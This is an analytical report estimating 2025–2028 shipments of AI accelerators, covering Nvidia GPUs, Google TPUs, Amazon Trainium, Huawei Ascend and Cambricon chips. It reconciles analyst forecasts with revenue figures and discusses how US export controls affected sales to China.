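TrendForce probably did not count Nvidia's unsold chips in its 2025 figure. It said it was forecasting shipments, and before it cut Hoppers' share of 2026 shipments, it expected them to make up 10 percent, which probably included the unsold H200s. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 of those at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia wrote off another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. Including both would raise the 2025 total to about 6.1 million, and KeyBanc's forecast of 8 to 8.5 million for 2026 would then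 be an increase of 31 to 39 percent.

The forecast's date could better explain why it is low. TrendForce made it in early April, before the largest buyers raised their spending plans again, and has since raised its AI server forecast by three percentage points. But the same increase would bring its forecast of GPU growth to only about 29 percent, still below the bottom of the range that Nvidia's revenue supports.

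TrendForce was right that units would grow much more slowly than revenue. If GPU units grew 47 percent, that growth accounts for a little over half of the revenue growth in proportional terms, and higher revenue per GPU accounts for the rest. Using Nvidia's revenue growth to estimate the growth in its GPU shipments would still overstate it by a factor of two.

### Fewer extra units in 2027 and 2028

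Nomura expects units and revenue to grow at very different rates in 2027. According to 杨, it forecasts 54 percent more AI servers worldwide and 143 percent more revenue from them, about $886 billion. Revenue per server would rise 58 percent:

2.43 ÷ 1.54 = 1.58

Nomura expects this increase to come from more powerful systems and from higher prices for memory, packaging, CPUs and circuit boards. Price was also the main reason for its latest revision, which raised its 2027 revenue forecast by 32 percent but its forecast for the number of servers by only about 5 percent.

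Nomura's forecasts imply that Nvidia's rack shipments will grow only 25 percent in 2027, from 60,000 to 75,000. It expects custom accelerators to grow much faster. TrendForce forecast in August that NVL72 shipments would grow by more than 50 percent in 2027. From Nomura's base of 60,000, that would be over 90,000 racks, compared with Nomura's 75,000. KeyBanc's April forecast was closer to Nomura's, with Nvidia's CoWoS capacity growing 29 percent, to 840,000 wafers.

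TrendForce also expects the value of NVL72 racks to rise 214 percent in 2027, to more than $710 billion. That implies about $226 billion in 2026, or a plausible $3.8 million for each of Nomura's 60,000 racks. The 2027 figure is harder to believe, because it exceeds the data-centre revenue that Nvidia's outlook implies. The outlook implies total revenue of about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, of which data centres would bring in about $690 billion if they keep the 93 percent share that TrendForce cites. Other companies supply some of the racks' parts, but Nvidia also sells many GPUs outside these racks. Either TrendForce's rack prices are too high or Nvidia's outlook is too low.

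CoWoS capacity will also be a less reliable guide to shipments. Nomura expects TSMC to be able to process about 2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, nearly 80 percent more than in 2026, but to produce only 1.81 million because memory, CPUs and circuit boards will be scarce. The unused capacity of 190,000 wafers would be enough for about 2.8 million Blackwell-sized packages, so multiplying full capacity by packages per wafer would overestimate output by that amount.

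Nomura expects AI server shipments to grow by only about 3 percent in 2028. It tracks plans for 79.7 gigawatts of AI data centres, but only about 37 gigawatts are confirmed or on schedule. Funding, government policy, power supply and construction could delay the rest. Its forecast for 2027 also depends on unfinished sites, because Nomura expects SpaceX and neoclouds to buy 55 to 60 percent of Nvidia's racks. TrendForce estimated that the five largest North American cloud companies, which have far more money of their own, would still buy about 60 percent in 2026.

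The supply of computing power could keep growing even if the number of servers grew by only 3 percent. Nomura expects TSMC's CoWoS output to rise another 29 percent in 2028, to 2.34 million wafers. Larger packages, such as Huang's four-die Rubin Ultra design, would use some of that increase, but each would provide more computing power. However, such a low server forecast for 2028 is mainly a judgement about whether companies will finish their data centres on time, which cannot be determined from CoWoS figures.

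## Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

GPU forecasts leave out the chips that cloud companies design for themselves, of which Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the two largest families. These chips are harder to count than GPUs because the designer is also the main user. Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip, but Google records none when it installs a TPU in its own data centre, and neither Google nor Amazon regularly publishes volumes.

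Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which also does their physical design. Broadcom reports its AI revenue every quarter, so outsiders can use it to estimate what Google spends. Amazon does more of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. Its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU, so their accounts are a weaker guide to Amazon's spending.

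### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which also includes networking chips. Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up about 65 to 70 percent of that revenue. In 2024 the main customers for these accelerators were Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year.

| Step for 2024 | Calculation | Result |
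|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue | As reported | $12.2 billion |
| Custom accelerators | 65 to 70 percent | $8 to $8.5 billion |
| Google's TPUs | Less about $1 billion from Meta | $7 to $7.5 billion |

The next step is to divide by a price, which Google and Broadcom don't publish. Epoch AI adds up what each TPU version costs to make, including the logic die, memory, packaging, circuit board and testing, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

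price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU (v7), costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. At the middle of that range, a 50 percent margin gives a price of about $10,100, and a 65 percent margin gives about $14,400. For a given amount of spending, assuming the higher margin therefore cuts the estimated number of chips by 30 percent.

Epoch AI's central estimate of Ironwood's price is $12,000, which agrees with a report in The Information. One research firm put the price at $8,000. If the manufacturing cost estimate is right, $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31 to 43 percent. In early 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, firmly rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45 to 50 percent as too low, so the $8,000 figure is probably too low as well.

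For 2024, the estimated number of chips depends more on the mix of TPU versions than on the margin. Google was buying the v5e, a small chip for running models, at about $2,700, and the v5p, a larger chip for training, at about $6,000. The table shows $7.25 billion divided by the average price for each of four possible mixes.

| Share of v5e among the chips | Average price | TPUs in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
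| 100 percent | $2,700 | 2.7 million |
| 75 percent | $3,525 | 2.1 million |
| 50 percent | $4,350 | 1.7 million |
| None | $6,000 | 1.2 million |

The same spending can therefore buy from 1.2 to 2.7 million chips. Google doesn't disclose the mix, so Epoch AI relies on product announcements and conversations with experts. The experts said that TPU production switches quickly from one version to the next, unlike Nvidia's, where generations overlap for several quarters.

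The mix of chip versions affects estimates of computing power more than estimates of the number of chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its model to assume faster switches to new TPU versions and slightly lower margins. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5 percent, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36 percent, because the average chip in the new estimate was 29 percent more powerful.

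Broadcom's AI revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, including around $13 billion from custom accelerators. One of Epoch AI's methods scales Google's 2024 spending by the growth in its capital expenditure and gives $12 to $13 billion for TPUs. The top of that range would leave almost nothing for Meta and Broadcom's other customers. An estimate that Google accounted for 90 percent of the custom accelerator revenue gives a more plausible $12 billion. The investment bank Mizuho put TPU shipments that year at 2.4 million, according to 龙 in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*. Spending $12 billion on 2.4 million chips implies an average price of $5,000, which is between Epoch AI's prices for the v6e ($4,100) and the v5p, two of the main versions in production.

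### How the Trainium2 estimate went wrong

Outsiders can rarely check such an estimate against the company's own count, but Amazon disclosed that over 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed", which allowed a check on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 million.

The estimate was based on Project Rainier, the group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. In December 2024, *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) described it as a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2s. By autumn 2025 Amazon put its size at nearly 500,000. The next milestone was one million chips by the end of the year. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* presents this as the planned size of Rainier, but Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* presents it as the total number of chips Anthropic would be using.

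From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that two Rainier sites held about 1.03 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025: 714,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. To get from there to all Trainium2s, it had to guess how many were elsewhere:

total = chips at Rainier ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI has published a range for each share.

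| Assumptions | Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of both ranges | 70 percent | 60 percent | 2.5 million |
| Middle | 77.5 percent | 75 percent | 1.8 million |
| High end of both ranges | 85 percent | 90 percent | 1.4 million |

The original 2.5 million matches the low end of both ranges, and Amazon's figure matches the high end. The error was therefore probably to assume that Amazon had many Trainium2s outside Rainier. Amazon has since said that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2s, which would be over 70 percent of the 1.4 million.

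Epoch AI may also have counted too many chips at the sites. If New Carlisle had held only 500,000, the middle assumptions would have given 1.4 million as well.

An older supply-chain estimate would have been more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis's production chart shows about a quarter as many in 2024, which adds 275,000 and brings the total to almost 1.4 million. The close match is partly luck, because chips are delivered some time after they are packaged.

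Amazon's figure may also be too low or too high as a count of chips delivered by the end of 2025. If "landed" means running, the count leaves out chips that had been delivered but weren't yet running. But the figure seems to be as of 5 February 2026, when Amazon published it, so it may include five weeks of extra deliveries. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10 percent either way, which gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million chips.

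*An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch article, says the 1.4 million chips include three generations of Trainium. Amazon's earnings statement, which is the better source, refers specifically to Trainium2.

The number of older chips is even less certain. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Inferentia is an older Amazon design for running models. Subtracting the Trainium2s would leave about a million older chips, while SemiAnalysis's chart implies only about 200,000. Each older chip has about 30 percent of a Trainium2's computing power, so even a million would add only about a fifth to Amazon's total.

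Epoch AI's site estimates are still hard to reconcile with Amazon's total of 1.4 million chips. Epoch puts New Carlisle at 690,000 H100e in March 2026, which equals just over a million Trainium2s. New Carlisle and Madison together would then hold nearly all of Amazon's total. Either Amazon added many chips after February, perhaps including Trainium3s, or the site estimates are too high.

### TPU shipments in 2026

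Broadcom's custom accelerators brought in $12.2 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, as much as its whole AI business made in all of fiscal 2024. CRN reported AI revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter, 73 percent of it from custom accelerators.

HSBC estimated that Google would account for 78 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Applying that share to the quarter's custom-chip revenue, at $12,000 per TPU, gives about 790,000 TPUs. This is close to the 800,000 in Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, which suggests that he used Broadcom's fiscal quarters.

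The table below uses his figures for the middle two quarters. The first quarter's count is based on the $8.4 billion in AI revenue that VectorShift reports, two thirds of which came from custom accelerators. For the last quarter, the table assumes that TPU shipments grow as fast as Broadcom expects its AI revenue to grow.

| Broadcom's fiscal quarter | AI revenue | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $8.4 billion | 360,000 |
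| February to April 2026 | $11.2 billion | 485,000 |
| May to July 2026 | $16.7 billion | 800,000 |
| August to October 2026 | $21.7 billion (guidance) | 1.04 million |
| Fiscal 2026 | $58 billion | 2.7 million |

The second quarter's revenue is what remains of the $58 billion that TrendForce (2026) gives for AI semiconductors in the fiscal year. (CRN describes the $58 billion as Broadcom's total revenue, but the last two quarters alone would exceed that.)

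Shifting the period by two months to match calendar 2026 raises the count to 3.1 million if shipments stay at the latest pace, or 3.4 million if they keep growing by 30 percent a quarter. The count may miss some chips, because the share HSBC assigns to Google might not include TPUs that Broadcom delivers directly to Anthropic.

### Sales to outside customers

Until 2026 Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, large increases in TPU orders for 2026 appeared in the supply chain in August 2025 because Google was about to sell systems to other companies. In September Counterpoint Research attributed an order worth about $10 billion to OpenAI, but the buyer was Anthropic. OpenAI was developing its own chip with Broadcom, so this mistake could lead to the order being left out of a TPU count. At $12,000 each, $10 billion would buy more than 800,000 TPUs.

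Anthropic's computing plans for 2027 grew within months. In March 2026 Broadcom expected to supply it with over 3 gigawatts in 2027. In April City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* put the amount at roughly 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, and by June TrendForce was reporting 5 gigawatts. Broadcom also plans to deliver a gigawatt of Ironwood chips to Anthropic in 2026, and Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027.

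Tan's outlook allows a rough estimate of the number of chips involved. He expects to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over two years for about 30 gigawatts of computing, or $11.7 billion per gigawatt. If 73 percent of that is spent on accelerators at $12,000 each, a gigawatt contains about 700,000 TPUs. Anthropic would then receive more than a fifth of the TPUs shipped in 2026.

More buyers followed in the autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, that Oracle would rent them out, and that Anthropic had about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs. Alphabet told investors demand came from nearly 100 customers, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026).

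None of these disclosures includes a number of chips. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports a claim by Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, that Google's TPU sales business is twice the size of its nearest cloud rival's, but that claim doesn't include a number of chips either.

### TPU forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Analysts mostly expected more TPUs in 2026 than Broadcom's revenue supports. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) gives UBS's forecast, and Parameter reported the forecast from GF Securities, a Chinese broker. Two later forecasts come from TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026), which cites the financial firm Fubon, and Duprey's *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (2026). The 2026 figure for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, follows from the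 growth rate in its *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Forecaster | TPUs in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | UBS | 3.7 million | Not given | Not given |
| March | GF Securities | 4.5 million | 7.9 million | Not given |
| June | Mizuho | 4.3 million | 10.7 million | Over 35 million |
| July | Fubon | Not given | Not given | 12 to 15 million |
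| August | Reported by Duprey | Not given | 8.8 million | Not given |
| October | DIGITIMES | 3.4 million | 8.0 million | Not given |

DIGITIMES has the closest forecast for 2026, though it published in October. The GF Securities and Mizuho forecasts look about 30 to 45 percent too high, unless the two firms counted chips as they left the packaging line. GF Securities had just raised its 2027 forecast from 6 million, mainly because it expected more sales to outside customers.

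Broadcom expects AI revenue of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027. If chip prices and custom accelerators' share of revenue stay the same, that would equal sales of 7 million chips, so Broadcom would supply at most 7 million TPUs. Forecasts of 8 million or more therefore depend on fast growth at the end of the calendar year or on a second supplier, the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek. MediaTek designs the TPU 8t, and Broadcom designs the TPU 8i.

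In November the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the 8i by about a million chips, or 20 percent, and would order more of the 8t. According to 钛媒体's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*, Google made the change because chips and data-centre power were scarce. A model based only on Broadcom's revenue would include the cut but not the additional 8t chips.

Mizuho's figure of 35 million chips for 2028 came from a survey of suppliers and was five times the estimate from the bank's own model. 龙 quotes a market observer who wondered whether the figure was just an extended trend line. Counterpoint forecast only 15 million custom accelerators in 2028 for all the large cloud companies combined.

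Broadcom's outlook is also hard to reconcile with 35 million chips. Its AI revenue of $230 billion in fiscal 2028 would include about $168 billion from custom accelerators. If Broadcom supplied all 35 million, that would be $4,800 per chip, which is about what an Ironwood costs to make. Fubon's figure of 12 to 15 million is more plausible, but Fubon doubts that TSMC could package that many and thinks Google may also need Intel's packaging.

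### Trainium in 2026

Amazon has not published a total for Trainium3 or for its 2026 shipments. On its October earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. A year has 31.5 million seconds:

31.5 million ÷ 14 = 2.25 million accelerators a year

This is an upper limit for Trainium, because Amazon also installs Nvidia's GPUs. If the 2 million GPUs Amazon has agreed to deploy by July 2028 arrive evenly over about two years, it would install a million a year, leaving roughly 1.2 million Trainiums. That would be close to the 1.1 million Trainium2s that Epoch AI estimates Amazon received in 2025, though newer Trainiums are more powerful.

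EconoTimes reported that Amazon's custom-chip business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $25 billion a year. Dividing this by Trainium2's cost of about $4,000 would give more than 6 million chips, which is far too many. Amazon still rents out its chips instead of selling them, so the revenue includes cloud services and payments for chips installed in earlier years. It probably also includes revenue from Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor.

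Anthropic has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, and OpenAI has a deal for 2 gigawatts. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said the company intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. That could make shipments easier to count, because Amazon would earn revenue from the chips themselves.

### Why market shares differ

TrendForce forecast in January that custom accelerators would account for 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. DIGITIMES's growth rates imply a much higher share, with custom chips making up 7.2 million, or 46 percent, of 15.8 million high-end accelerators that year.

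The two forecasts count different things. TrendForce counts servers, which can hold different numbers of chips, and its GPU servers probably include many with cheaper cards that DIGITIMES leaves out. Both forecasts can be right if the average custom server holds about twice as many high-end accelerators as the average GPU server.

The share depends on the unit, even when the same chips are counted. Nvidia and Broadcom both had fiscal quarters running from about May to July 2026, so their results are easy to compare. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion. If networking made up its usual 16 percent, about $75 billion came from compute. At $43,000 per package, that is about 1.7 million Blackwells, each equal to about 2.7 H100e.

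| Measure | Google's TPUs | Nvidia's GPUs | TPU share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | 32 percent |
| Computing power | 2.0 million H100e | 4.7 million H100e | 30 percent |
| Revenue of the seller | $9.6 billion | $75 billion | 11 percent |

Google's share of chips, whether measured by number or computing power, was nearly three times its share of revenue. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's larger profit margin. Nvidia's prices also cover some CPUs and other server parts, while the TPU price leaves out Google's own design costs, so the TPU's real cost advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

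Trainium2 made up a larger share of AI chips than of computing power, and its share of spending was smaller still. The 1.1 million Trainium2 chips delivered in 2025 provided as much computing power as about 730,000 H100s. They cost Amazon about $4.4 billion, which would have bought roughly 100,000 Blackwells with the computing power of 280,000 H100s.

Nvidia chips still provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon chips provide much of the rest. Epoch AI's data on chip owners also show that Google owned more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

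A forecast of GPUs alone would also miss most of the growth in 2027, which DIGITIMES expects to come from custom accelerators. It forecasts that shipments of these chips will more than double to 15.3 million, overtaking GPUs for the first time, while GPU shipments from all vendors will rise 25 percent to 10.7 million. Total shipments would grow by 64.5 percent. GPU forecasts also need to account for custom chips because both use high-bandwidth memory, substrates and circuit boards, which DIGITIMES expects to be scarce. If Google and Amazon secure more of these parts, Nvidia may have to ship fewer GPUs even if demand for them stays the same.

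## Export controls and chip shipments in China

DIGITIMES' forecast of 26 million AI accelerators in 2027 depends on how many parts factories can make and how many chips customers want. Sales to China also depend on what the US and Chinese governments allow. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its controls on AI chips unevenly since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Forecasters who extended past shipment trends could not account for these decisions.

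| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China instead of the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800 | Nvidia sold the much weaker H20 from February 2024 |
| April 2025 | Restriction of the H20 | H20 sales collapsed |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Permission for licensed H200 sales | Few chips arrived, because China withheld approval for large imports |
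| November 2026 | Licences for shipments to five more countries and for remote access | Nvidia reportedly stopped server deliveries to four of the countries |

After the October 2023 ban, the number of chips Nvidia made for China grew much faster than their total computing power. Nvidia shipped about 120,000 H800s in 2023 and 960,000 H20s in 2024, eight times as many. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as an H100 but had slower links to other chips. Each H20 was equivalent to only about 0.15 H100s, so the H20s provided about 144,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in total, a fifth more than the H800s.

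### What the H20 restriction cost

Nvidia still sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter in the spring of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 400,000 chips at $11,400 each, Epoch AI's central estimate of the price that year. If sales had continued at the same rate, Nvidia would have sold another $13.8 billion of H20s by January 2026, equal to 7 percent of its data-centre revenue for the fiscal year.

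Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which would have sold for about $7 to $8 billion. This excludes chips that Nvidia would have gone on to make, so the $13.8 billion figure is probably closer to the full loss. However, the $13.8 billion figure assumes that Chinese demand would have held up, and the large H20 orders that Nvidia hoped for later in 2025 never came.

The restriction also made Nvidia's overall growth weaker than its growth outside China. Data-centre revenue rose 5 percent in the quarter to July 2025, from $39.1 billion to $41.1 billion. With another $4.6 billion of H20 sales, it would have risen 17 percent. AMD estimated that the same rules would cut annual revenue from its China chip, the MI308, by $1.5 to $1.8 billion. That is about a quarter of its estimated accelerator revenue for 2025, so AMD lost proportionally more than Nvidia.

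TrendForce slightly cut its forecast for 2025 growth in AI server shipments, to about 24 percent. The size of the cut is a poor measure of Nvidia's loss because TrendForce counts servers with any vendor's chips. A Chinese company that bought Huawei chips instead of H20s did not change the total.

### The H200 needed two governments' approval

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, and a rule in January 2026 allowed officials to consider applications case by case. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

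The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power, so allowing its export to China loosened the controls much more than allowing the H20 had. But few H200s reached China.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies requested American licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| The United States approved | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| China might approve, according to a report in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
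| Nvidia sold, August to October 2026 | About 94,000 |

The first two rows, from AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), include AMD's MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the government's records label the 879,000 chips "Approved, not shipped". In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few had been shipped.

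China's government was the main obstacle to H200 imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that officials wanted companies to use H200s in limited numbers for training and Chinese chips for running models. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Scarcity raised prices on the unofficial market, where a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is roughly $109,000 per GPU, or four times Epoch AI's central price for a Hopper chip.

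The last row of the table is estimated from revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed Hopper sales to China of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, which is about 94,000 chips at $25,600 each. In the previous quarter, Hopper sales to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so they add at most 35,000 chips. Nvidia had therefore booked sales of no more than about 130,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Most of the Hong Kong chips were probably still unsold, and perhaps came from the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025.

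Forecasters had allowed for some of this risk, but not enough. Even after its April cut, TrendForce expected Hoppers to make up 7 percent of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026. If Nvidia sold 4.75 million GPUs in 2025, that share would be about 420,000 Hoppers, more than three times the sales to China up to October. KeyBanc's forecast that month included a million Hoppers.

Colette Kress told investors in November that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's guidance for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China.

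Chinese companies may still buy a lot from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. The order is worth over $35 billion at list price, or about $11,700 per card, which is close to the price of an H20. Either Nvidia expects to deliver these cards later, or it does not count them as data-centre compute. A tally of all data-centre GPUs, like the one TechInsights made for 2023, might include them and show a large jump in units, but Epoch AI's count of flagship chips would leave them out.

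### Southeast Asia and rented computing power

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. According to 虎嗅网's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive, conceded at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that using chips in Singapore remotely was basically no different from having them.

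A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100:

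989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 760 H100s

About four NVL72 racks of Blackwell chips would reach the same threshold, so the rule covers any serious AI cluster. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. A week later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro told customers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to be shipped, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The halt may last only until the companies work out how to comply. It could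 affect installations before it affects Nvidia's revenue, because server makers may already have bought the chips in the undelivered servers.

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that the computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. The increase of 1.8 million H100e is equivalent to about 670,000 Blackwells, or roughly a tenth of the Blackwells and Rubins that Nvidia probably sold in 2026.

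Nvidia may lose few of those sales, because chips are still in short supply and it can sell them to buyers elsewhere. It raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 to 75 percent after the government announced the rule. Chinese companies have fewer alternatives. Tencent said that reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

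### Restricted chips that reached China

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips despite the controls. At 1,500 watts per H100, that would be about a million H100 equivalents, and more if many of the chips were Blackwells.

Some public evidence of chip smuggling into China comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap can arise without smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figure. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but the machines from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers cost.

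Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Nvidia earns $25 to $30 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems, so $11 billion would buy at most about 0.44 gigawatts. The trade data are good evidence of large-scale diversion, but the rest of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate depends on shipments in earlier years, shipments by other routes, and the researchers' private sources.

Diversion changes the split between countries but not the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded the sale. Huang's counts of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwell packages exclude China, but they would include a chip that a Malaysian company bought and sent on to China.

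### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei does not publish volumes, and estimates of its output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI collected figures from the Commerce Department, Bloomberg, the investment firm Bernstein and SemiAnalysis. The last column of the table gives these figures in H100 equivalents (H100e), using the ratios implied by Epoch AI's totals, 0.35 for the older 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

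| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | Not given | 230,000 for the 910C alone |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei imported compute dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from abroad. Epoch AI suggests this explanation for the low figure, and it is the most plausible one because a simple counting error would have to be enormous. The American government also has an interest in showing that its controls work, but that alone is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

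The other estimates disagree for reasons other than scope. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's totals differ by only 15 percent, but their figures for the 910C differ by almost a factor of two. As a result, SemiAnalysis's estimate contains over 40 percent more computing power. The 910C has two compute dies and the 910B has one, so analysts who start from the same number of dies will get fewer chips if they assume more 910Cs. Stored dies could also widen the spread, because production estimates may include them and estimates of finished chips will not.

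Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's higher figure for the 910C because SemiAnalysis published a detailed analysis, while the other estimates appeared only in news reports. This is reasonable, but it means Epoch AI's estimate doesn't independently support SemiAnalysis's. The total implied by Bernstein's mix of chips also falls outside Epoch AI's 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, so the range looks too narrow.

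The estimates for 2024 were closer together. Three sources put 910B output at 400,000 to 450,000, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Epoch AI's totals imply that the number of Ascend chips rose about 1.8-fold in 2025, while their computing power rose almost threefold because Huawei switched to the 910C.

### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, publishes the number of chips it sells. The total includes cheap chips for small devices, so Epoch AI had to subtract those to find the number of Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main data-centre chip.

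| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold in 2025 | As reported | 117,436 |
| All chips sold in 2024 | 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 (growth of 201.57 percent) | About 38,900 |
| Siyuan 590s in 2024 | 127,673 produced in 2025 ÷ 5.0984 | About 25,000 |
| Small chips in 2024 | 38,900 less 25,000 | About 13,900 |
| Price of a small chip | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,900 | About 470 yuan |
| Small chips in 2025 | 3.39 million yuan ÷ 470 yuan | About 7,200 |
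| Siyuan 590s in 2025 | 117,436 less 7,200 | About 110,000 |

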